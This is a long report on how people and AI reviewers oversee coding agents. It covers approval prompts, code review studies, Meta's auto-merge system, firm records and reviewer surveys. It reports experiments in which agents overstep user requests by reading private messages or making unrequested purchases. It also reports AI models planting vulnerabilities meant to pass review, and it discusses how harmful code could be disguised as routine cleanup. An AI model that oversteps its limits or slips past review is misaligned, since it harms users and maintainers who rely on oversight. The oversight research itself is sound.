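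The effect also appears in skilled work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Fatigue and rarity could each explain why Anthropic's testers did worse in long sessions. By the fiftieth harmless prompt, a tester was probably more tired and had also learned to expect harmless prompts. A break or a shorter session would relieve tiredness but wouldn't make harmful prompts any less rare. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert to rare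 ones. A company could try similar practice by planting fake harmful commands among real prompts and telling users when they miss one.

### Fewer prompts and better prompts

People are not necessarily more careful when they are asked for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

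People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, for participants to decide. This group blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions, even though most of the actions they reviewed should have been blocked.

A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Overall, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. The cause is uncertain because Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, and its members saw only the actions that their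 own rules left open. Still, the result does not support the idea that people use the attention they save to scrutinize the remaining requests.

Not all of these approvals were careless. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travelers would welcome it. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

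The information in an approval prompt can matter more than the number of prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them unsafe. In one case, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send the auditor an innocuously named file that it had built from the raw invoices. Someone who saw only that last request could not have known it broke the rule.

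The volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when the screen showed a short description of the action. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. A fourth screen presented the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence, for example that the file came from raw invoice rows, and approvals fell to 24%. The drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each screen, but the overall drop from 55% is large.

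The volunteers took longer with the fuller screens and refused more safe requests. A typical decision took 33 seconds with the consequence screen and 16 with the short description, so someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. The consequence screen also depends on software to work out the consequence. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer might get no warning about roughly one in nine.

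| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests stopped | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, stated consequence | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

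Reviewers stopped the smallest share of harmful actions where harm was rarest, which is consistent with the low-prevalence effect. But the experiments used different people, tasks and definitions of harm, so rarity may explain only part of the difference.

### People reviewing code

Code reviewers usually have more time than someone answering a prompt, but they often miss security faults unless somebody tells them to look. Braz and colleagues (2022), in *Less is more*, gave 150 people a code change with planted vulnerabilities. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find one. A security checklist gave no significant further benefit, even when the researchers tailored it to the vulnerabilities in that change. Much of the problem seemed to be a lack of attention to security rather than a lack of knowledge.

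Machine advice can also direct a reviewer's attention, sometimes to the wrong place. Automation bias, or over-reliance on such advice, can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong suggestion or to stop looking because the machine has raised no alarm. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano and colleagues, 2024) compared experts who started from a machine-written review with experts who started from nothing. The first group concentrated on the places the machine had pointed out. They found more minor problems but no more major ones, and they saved no time.

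The models that write such comments have since improved a great deal, but more recent experiments suggest that people still defer to ready-made answers. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Telling them that an AI rather than a person had written the revision made no detectable difference. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept plausible fixes that are hard to check.

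Labeling code as AI-generated seems to change how people read it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it was labeled, but their eyes moved across it in much the same way. The researchers took this to mean that they were no more thorough. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score how many each person found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

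Earlier results on labels are also mixed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, 37 students accepted changes labeled as machine-written slightly less often. In the other, 28 participants checked and repaired AI-written code somewhat better when they knew that AI had written it.

At a company where nearly everyone uses AI, telling reviewers that code was written with AI may have little effect on their judgment. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The engineers' ratings did not change when they were told that the author had used AI, but they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when told that the author was a principal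 engineer rather than a beginner. Reviewers might extend the same trust to an agent that submits work through a senior engineer's account.

Butler and colleagues did not report how many bugs the engineers caught. But some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in reviewing AI-written changes as work still to be done.

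### AI reviewers

AI reviewers have become much better at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, took real bugs that people had found and fixed, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that request without telling them it contained a bug. The best model available in February 2026 identified the bug in its five most serious comments 47.7% of the time. By July, a newer model did so 71.9% of the time. The highest possible score was probably below 100%, because three of the 40 cases the researchers checked by hand were not valid tests.

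The July model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure is more encouraging for a project that already has human review, since the original reviewers had let those bugs through. But the agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that require knowledge of other parts of the program. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where such bugs were more common. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions of a change instead of checking the code. The score counts only the known bugs that an agent found, so it doesn't measure how many of its other comments would have wasted a maintainer's time.

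A planted vulnerability is a harder test, because its author wants it to pass review. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), six AI models produced 1,088 working vulnerabilities in widely used open-source libraries, and three AI reviewers caught 85%, 88% and 91% of them. A vulnerability counted as caught only if the exploit no longer worked on the code the reviewer left behind, which is a stricter standard than most projects need. The best reviewer, GPT-6-Sol, often rejected the change but then repaired the wrong lines, which counted as a miss. If the project had discarded every change that GPT-6-Sol rejected, at most about 2% of the vulnerabilities would have got through.

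The 2% figure may make the reviewer look better than it is. In about nine out of ten of the wrong repairs, GPT-6-Sol's report never mentioned the planted code. It rejected those changes for other reasons, and might reject many good changes for similar reasons. Before relying on the reviewer, a project would need to know how often it rejects good changes.

Extra material can also make AI reviewers miss more vulnerabilities. One of the other reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5, caught 90% of a set of 143 vulnerabilities when it saw only the relevant commits, and 80% when it saw them within a long stretch of project history.

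Using several reviewers helped less than expected from their separate scores. Of the 1,088 vulnerabilities, 28 got past all three reviewers, compared with about two if the reviewers had missed them independently. This was partly because some vulnerabilities were harder for every reviewer to find. A reviewer from a second company still caught about two-thirds of what a Claude reviewer missed, so adding a different model can be worthwhile.

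A model may find mistakes in its own code if asked. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 vulnerable programs to the models that had written them and requested a security review. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. The request seems to matter, as with the people in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, but it doesn't give the model facts it lacks. In another of Zietsman's tests, a function estimated interest rates by the wrong method, and all five AI reviews raised a different concern and declared the method correct.

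### From the laboratory to merges and payments

Most of these catch rates would probably change at work, though not all in the same direction. Participants who know someone is watching may try harder than usual, but they also have little to lose by approving a command that can't damage anything they own. A maintainer knows the project, can run its tests and can question the author, whereas Khojah and colleagues gave participants short, self-contained files with no tests and ten minutes to review each one.

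Real reviewers probably miss more harmful changes than most experiments suggest, because such changes are rarer in practice. Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues were unsafe, and a maintainer who expected so many bad changes would read very differently. None of the code review experiments here varied how often faults appeared, so they don't show how steeply detection would fall as faults became rarer. The mammography study suggests that rarity reduces detection even when reviewers are experienced and the stakes are high.

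Comparisons within an experiment should carry over to real workplaces better than the absolute rates do. If people in a study stop more harmful actions when they can see an action's history, people in an office probably will too, even if the rates differ from those in the study.

For payments, the experiments apply to the user's confirmation of a purchase, not to the bank's later decision. Among Yan's participants who decided on every action, about a third approved the lounge pass and about a third approved $12 of travel insurance, neither of which had been requested. They were spending imaginary money, so real cardholders might refuse more often. But if a user carelessly approves an agent's purchase, it may look entirely normal to the bank.

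Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when changing important live systems. An engineer at the software company Gusto, quoted by Vorwerck, does this by leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand. The 13.6% figure may not apply to people who choose to inspect a few risky actions, because the testers were clicking through dozens of routine ones. The experiment didn't test anyone working that way, so it can't show how much better they would do.

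## Company and repository records of code review

Engineers at firms that adopt AI coding agents write much more code, but their colleagues take longer to approve it. The largest set of records to show this comes from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, used these records to study how firms changed after adopting AI. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms up to March 2026. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the November version covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers up to August 2026.

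### Firms before and after coding agents

A firm's reviews may slow down for reasons unrelated to agents, so comparing the firm before and after adoption can't isolate the effect of agents. Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts in January, and its average review time rises from 10 hours to 16 by June. At a second firm, which hasn't adopted yet, review time rises from 10 hours to 12 over the same period. The method subtracts the second firm's two-hour increase from the first firm's six-hour increase and attributes the remaining four hours to adoption. When the second firm adopts in July, firms still without agents become its comparison group. The final estimate averages many such comparisons.

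The method works only if the firms would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because legal approval, security checks and trials delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that need not be related to a firm's growth. A firm that reorganized its engineering teams just as it bought the agents could still distort the result.

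| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The August figures for review time and comments come from *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag. It also reports that reviewers asked for changes on 25% of pull requests, up from 13%. A French news article, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, likewise reports a 49% rise in review time and a near doubling of change requests.

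All these averages include engineers who work at an adopting firm but don't use the agents, so the effect on those who do is probably larger. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, had much less effect. In the August version, the estimated increase in the number of pull requests from these assistants was 5%, which could have been chance.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work mainly by counting resolved tasks in Jira, a program teams use to plan and track work. A task counts only once its code is in use. In the August version, they found no significant increase and could rule out one above 12%. The November version's estimate is 13.7%, slightly above that limit. It uses five more months of records and a different set of firms, so recent agents may be producing more finished work, or the estimate may be unstable. The headlines about the August version, which said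 that agents produced more code but no more software, now look too strong.

Tasks might also have become larger, so counting them could miss some of the gain. The August version used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between writing and finishing code in a study of public code by more than 100,000 GitHub developers. AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, cumulatively raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

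### More pull requests or weaker drafts

In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start. Queueing theory predicts longer waits when more pull requests arrive, but the 35.7% rise probably doesn't explain the delay by itself, because firms also moved people from writing code to reviewing it. Woodruff reports that reviewing labor rose by an estimated 43.4%, while coding labor fell by 22.7%. If each pull request took as much work to review as before, the extra labor would have more than covered the rise in pull requests, and waits should have become shorter.

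One likely reason they didn't is that reviewers must look at more pull requests twice. Suppose every request for changes leads to exactly one more review. A team that used to receive 100 pull requests and asked for changes on 13 had to do 113 reviews. After adoption, it receives about 136 and asks for changes on a quarter of them, so it has to do 170. That is a 50% increase, compared with 43.4% more labor. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two versions of the paper, but it suggests that both explanations are partly right. Most of the extra work comes from the larger number of pull requests, and the second reviews push the total beyond what the added reviewers can handle.

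Larger pull requests don't seem to be the cause. According to Pipeline Mag, the August version found no significant change in their size. In the November version, lines of code grew only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, which implies about 6% more lines per pull request on average.

Unless the paper's count excludes comments by AI tools, they could account for nearly the whole increase in comments, which makes the increase weaker evidence of poor drafts. AI review tools wrote 23.3% of review comments at the firms in the August version. If a set of pull requests used to get 100 comments, all from people, and now gets 135, then about 31 of the 135 come from AI and 104 from people.

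Reviewers may also be returning more drafts because firms have tightened their rules. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a new company rule requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. Only one person on the project could give that approval, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. When a firm responds to agents with a stricter rule, the rule and the quality of the code change at about the same time, so a difference-in-differences design can't separate their effects.

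The rule in this case was a response to outages caused by AI-generated commits, so weak drafts were at least part of the explanation. Once in force, though, the rule would delay sound changes too. A shortage of permitted approvers would mainly lengthen the wait for review to begin. But reviews also took 58.5% longer once they had begun, which suggests that queues for approval aren't the whole explanation. The rule was described in only one of 21 interviews, so we can't tell from it how many firms did the same. Researchers could find out by recording when each firm changed its approval settings and checking whether reviews also slowed at firms that didn't change them.

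The labor figures understate how hard it is to add reviewers. In the November version, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, so an engineer with spare time in another department may be of little help. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that managers who see these numbers will shorten review times by approving more changes automatically, which would look the same on a chart as better reviewing.

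### Meta's larger changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in a change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer at Meta now produces about three times as many lines for colleagues to review.

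Over the same year, the share of changes that reviewers dealt with within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Meta's figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the delay the agents caused. But the company's engineers concluded that having people read most changes would no longer work.

The increase in size also limits what the Jellyfish records can show about other companies. If a change doubles in length, reviewers may take longer and find more to correct even when each line is as good as before. Changes have also grown outside Meta. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in data from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. The evidence that drafts are weaker is therefore strongest at firms like those in the August version, where size stayed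 about the same.

### AI reviewers in daily use

Nearly 80% of the firms in the August version had used an AI reviewer by March 2026, according to Pipeline Mag, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. They wrote 23.3% of all comments, so on the pull requests where they appeared, they must have left an average of about twice as many comments as a typical pull request receives from people and programs combined.

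The number of comments an AI reviewer leaves doesn't show how many were useful. A reasonable test is whether a comment leads the author to fix something. A lack of comments is equally hard to interpret. The investment company Wealthfront runs an AI reviewer that leaves no comments on most pull requests, which may be correct if most of them are sound. So far, AI review doesn't seem to have saved people much work. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found that developers who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests.

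Meta has given its AI reviewer more authority. Its system, called RADAR, can approve and merge some changes without a person, after a series of checks:

1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change. A program that makes one fixed kind of edit, with no AI involved, can get approval once for all its changes. AI-generated changes must pass the later checks one at a time.
2. For changes by Meta's code-editing agent, RADAR looks at the record of the instructions the agent was following. Over the previous 60 days, changes made under those instructions must have caused no production incidents (failures in a live service) and few reverts. RADAR also limits how many such changes it will merge in a day.
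3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. An AI-generated change must normally be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its instructions are on an approved list. For changes written by people, the default is the safest 5%.
4. A language model reads the code. It can accept the change only if it is at least 8 out of 10 confident and every edit is of a safe kind, such as formatting, adding tests or removing unused code.
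5. Automatic tests run before the change is merged.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Engineers reverted its changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common. Houck calculates that the median change closed 3.3 times as fast as with human review.

RADAR handles only changes that already look safe, so these results don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. Incidents would then be 13.5 times as common among the flagged changes as among the rest, even if both groups received the same review. RADAR also excludes changes by file, author and type of edit, so selection could explain much of the fiftyfold difference. Meta could measure the effect of the review itself by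 sending a random half of the eligible changes to people and comparing the outcomes.

The selection is still valuable because it frees reviewers for riskier work. But the records concern ordinary mistakes, and someone planting harmful code would try to make it look like a routine cleanup. RADAR may also reduce the supply of human reviewers in the long run. Engineers get to know a program partly by reviewing it, and Houck notes that the RADAR team sees a risk that this learning will decline as automation expands.

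### Agent pull requests in public repositories

Most studies of agents' work in public projects use AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents in 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). It identifies agents by their GitHub accounts, labels that agent platforms add and information attached to commits (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026). It will therefore miss code that a person copies from an agent and submits without any of these marks.

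Researchers usually study a subset of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 repositories that each have at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of these pull requests, while Claude Code wrote only 459, or about 1%. An average across agents therefore mostly reflects Codex, and models from 2025. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev also doesn't record whether an agent acted on its own or a person told it to open the pull request.

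Maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular repositories. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Watanabe and colleagues that compared work the same developers submitted to the same projects with and without Claude Code. Maintainers merged less of the work done with Claude Code. The gap is therefore unlikely to arise only because weaker programmers use agents, although people may also give agents different tasks from those they do themselves.

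Larger agent changes are also less likely to be accepted, according to a study by Ehsani and colleagues that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes. Larger changes may contain more faults, or they may take more time to review than a volunteer is willing to spend. In either case, a submitter could reasonably send smaller changes, but splitting one change into ten doesn't reduce the total amount of code to review.

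The speed of decisions varies widely between agents. Li and colleagues found that reviews of Codex's pull requests were about ten times as fast as reviews of human ones. Accepted pull requests from Copilot took 17.2 hours, compared with 3.9 hours for people's. A very fast merge can mean that nobody read the code, or that a programmer worked with the agent, read the result and opened the pull request only when it was ready to merge.

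Changes merged without human review are also difficult to count. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected 11,048 closed agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Of these, 1,249 (11%) had no comment from a person. Among merged pull requests, the share was 9%. The number of unread changes could be lower or higher, because some maintainers read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, while others write "thanks" without reading it.

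Peralta and colleagues set these 1,249 aside and read a sample of 717 of the rest by hand, with two people classifying each case. In 56 of the 364 merged cases (15.4%), reviewers had visibly helped to get the change ready to merge. In half of those 56, they gave feedback and the agent revised its work, and in the other half they added commits themselves. Their help mostly concerned missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's own conventions, and seldom the main purpose of the change. Maintainers merged another 79.1% of the 364 without any visible round of corrections. The remaining cases were unclear.

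The 15.4% depends heavily on the mix of agents. Reviewers had to help with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but with only one of Codex's 167. Without Codex, the figure would be 28%. The 15.4% also doesn't measure how much time reviewers spent, since a correction might take a minute or an afternoon.

Public projects don't show the same slowdown as Jellyfish's customers. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in AIDev before and after agents arrived in their repositories. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Those changes may include AI, since developers in the comparison group could have been using agents that left no mark in the records.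 That would hide some of the agents' effect on review.

### What a merge rate leaves out

A merge rate is the share of pull requests that maintainers accept. It doesn't measure how safe an agent's work is or how well maintainers review it. Suppose two projects each receive 1,000 agent pull requests and merge 700, so both have a merge rate of 70%. One receives five harmful changes and merges all of them, while the other receives 50 and rejects them all. In a real repository, unlike in an experiment with planted faults, nobody knows how many harmful changes were submitted.

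A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. Peralta and colleagues found a clear technical failure, such as a failed test, in only 35.7% of the 353 rejected cases they read. Another 31.2% were rejected because of how the project's work was organized, such as when somebody had already fixed the problem or the pull request had gone inactive. In the remaining 33.1%, the record contained no reason. The two annotators agreed closely on these categories, so the missing reasons are mainly due to incomplete records rather than the method.

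This can change how agents compare. In the larger set from which the sample came, maintainers merged 71% of Codex's pull requests and 54% of Devin's, but the two agents' estimated rates of technical failure are much closer. Clear technical failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections in the sample and 24% of Devin's. If those shares hold in the larger set, about 14% of all Codex's pull requests failed for a clear technical reason, compared with 11% of Devin's. If every unexplained rejection was also a technical failure, the figures are about 24% and 25%.

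Rates for particular kinds of work have the same weakness. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah et al., 2026) found that maintainers rejected 1,497 of 3,225 proposed fixes (46.4%). The study covered four agents and excluded Codex because its label didn't show how much it had contributed to a fix. Codex has one of the highest merge rates in AIDev, so the 46.4% can't be generalized to all agents.

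Projects also differ in how readily they accept pull requests. Suppose one project merges 80% of the pull requests it receives and another merges 40%. An agent that sends 90 pull requests to the first project and 10 to the second has a merge rate of 76%, while an equally good agent that does the reverse has a rate of 44%. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) therefore argues that any comparison of agents across repositories has to account for the repository.

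### Faults after the merge

People discover many faults only when they use the merged code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked code from five agents after maintainers of popular repositories had accepted it, and found large differences in how often they later reverted it. The odds of a revert were half the baseline for the best agent and 1.31 times the baseline for the worst. If the baseline revert rate were 2%, these agents' rates would be about 1% and 2.6%. The agents differed from one another much more than they differed as a group from people.

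Agents' pull requests were no more likely than people's to contain security smells, which are patterns in code that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the program. The agents' pull requests also needed no more follow-up work per line. *Not All Agents Are Equal* suggests this may be because agents write cautious, conventional code or because people give them small, well-defined tasks. If the choice of tasks is the reason, the result might not hold once people give agents harder work.

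The size of a change also complicates these comparisons. Claude Code's pull requests had more security smells than the other agents', but their median size was about eight times that of the other groups, and a larger change has more places for a weakness to appear. Counting weaknesses per line would be fairer to the agent, but a maintainer who merges the whole change accepts every weakness in it.

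In the Jellyfish records, bug reports per developer showed no significant change after firms adopted agents. Woodruff interprets this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending them back. The rise in change requests fits that explanation, but the result could also occur if agents introduced few additional bugs. A misplaced button and a day-long outage also count the same in a tally of bug reports, and the paper has no data on outages.

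Code that secretly gives an attacker access may cause no visible trouble for months, so a project that has merged it can still have few bug reports and few reverts.

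## Surveys and interviews with code reviewers

A review may take two days because the reviewer read carefully, waited for an answer or couldn't work out what the change was for. Company records rarely distinguish these cases, so some researchers have asked the reviewers. Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. They don't name the company in their paper, but each is either listed at Microsoft or did the work as an intern there.

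The researchers found most interviewees by working down a list of the busiest reviewers in two large code repositories, but they sent the survey to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. About 9% of that sample replied.

### What makes review harder

Among the survey respondents, 62% said they had found it difficult to keep up with the code they were expected or wanted to review, and 18% disagreed. In the same survey, 56% said keeping up was harder than before authors used AI, and 22% said it was easier.

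| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 27% | 40% | 26% |
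| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Several interviewees complained about authors who had not read their own code. One asked colleagues why they had done something a certain way and was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another tried to coach an author's agent through review comments, but the agent still failed to make the fix. Such authors may be common elsewhere. In a survey by Sonar, a code review company, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it, according to IT Pro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*.

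Reviewers used to read less closely when the author had a good record, but that record means little if the author submits an agent's code without checking it. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as they would an intern's.

Although some aspects of review have become worse, descriptions of changes have improved, perhaps because AI writes them where authors used to leave the box empty. Survey respondents also said that authors now ignore their comments less often and that the same mistakes recur less, while interviewees reported the opposite. This may be because the interviewees have heavy workloads, or because one of their repositories contains old code, which AI handles poorly. Their experience is probably worse than a typical reviewer's, but people like them review a large share of the company's changes.

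### From lines to design

Most respondents (71%) said their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level matters, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools had already dealt with small faults. Others no longer had time to read every line. Reviewers also have to settle questions that teams used to discuss earlier, because an agent can build a prototype before anyone has agreed on the design.

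A reviewer who asks what a change is for may stop an unnecessary one, but can easily miss a fault in a single line. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how people normally view their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

### What reviewers say helps

When respondents chose the two most helpful measures that didn't depend on AI review tools, 27% picked expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it. Almost as many (26%) picked giving reviewers more context on the author's intent, and 19% picked writing down unwritten knowledge about the code. Fewer chose blocking very large or complex changes (11%) or telling reviewers how the author had made the change, including any use of AI (10%).

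Checking before submission also came first among ways to use AI in review. Of the respondents, 69% had run an AI reviewer on their changes before asking a person to look, or had seen this done. Running several AI passes or several agents on one change came second.

Both forms of self-review move work back to the author, which could discourage weak submissions because reading a change takes time. But an author who has an agent do the check spends almost no time on it, and the agent may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. One engineering manager reruns the team's AI check after submission to see whether the author used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend requiring the step, but they note that they measured only whether people found a strategy helpful, not whether it improved reviews.

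### Why AI review may not lighten the load

The study's central result is that neither using AI for review nor seeing AI-generated comments was associated with less difficulty in keeping up, regardless of how often respondents did either. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who hadn't. Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster.

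Overloaded reviewers may turn to AI first. Suppose AI users start with 12 hours of review a week and AI saves them three, while their colleagues have six hours and work by hand. The AI users still have nine hours, so a survey would find them more burdened even though AI had cut their work by a quarter. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The researchers also asked how much harder it had become to keep up, which partly accounts for people who were always busy, but not for those who adopted AI because their load had recently risen the most.

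AI review may also create work, and a reviewer who must check a page of comments as well as read the code may save little time. Just over half of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and a similar share found the comments too long or complex that often. The comments were difficult or slow to verify at least half the time for 28% of respondents.

Reviews can also get faster while the backlog grows. If AI cuts the time for each review by 20% but pull requests rise by 36%, as they did at Jellyfish's customers, total reviewing time still goes up by about 9%. And since 93% of respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they reviewed, few people in the survey were unaffected by the bots. If the bots help everyone on a team, comparing one member with another won't reveal the benefit.

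The result is good evidence that AI review had not solved the volume problem at this company by August 2026, but much weaker evidence that AI review doesn't help. A company could test whether it helps by turning it on for randomly chosen teams and comparing their backlogs with the other teams' backlogs.

### The LeadDev survey

A smaller survey suggests that the strain extends beyond one company. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since adopting AI, 38% of respondents had seen reviews slow down and 25% had seen them speed up.

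Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% mainly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

Nearly half of respondents (47%) said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. People usually review the code too. Since 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, at least 29% of respondents must have both kinds of review. Most respondents (74%) also said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, but this catches only false alarms, not faults the AI reviewer didn't flag.

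CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells an AI reviewer. People have more reason to buy a separate reviewer if they believe that review is the bottleneck and that an agent shouldn't check its own work. A sponsor can influence the choice of questions and which answers get attention, even if every respondent is honest. The respondents also chose to take part, and people who are struggling with review may be more willing to do so, a problem that a larger sample chosen in the same way would share.

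Estimates of how many people use AI for review vary widely. In an earlier LeadDev survey from 2026, 28% of respondents used it, while 82% of respondents in the study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues had used it. The two studies differed in their questions, dates and respondents, so neither number is a reliable estimate for programmers in general.

### Should a person approve every merge?

Some developers think a person should remain responsible for every change. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite guidelines from the security organization OWASP and the free operating system Debian that require human review of all pull requests. Osmani reports that Greg Foster of Graphite, a company that sells review tools, does not expect AI to replace "an actual human engineer signing off on a pull request".

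The best argument for this position is that somebody has to understand a program when it breaks, which is true even if people find no more bugs than machines do. That understanding comes from the learning that Meta's RADAR team expects to lose to automation. One interviewee called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and so was reluctant to let an agent take over. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, only 15% of engineers were very confident that they could reconstruct the reasoning behind an AI-assisted decision six months later. Reviewers may also know things that nobody has written down. About a third of respondents in the company study said AI review gave wrong feedback at least half the time because it lacked such knowledge.

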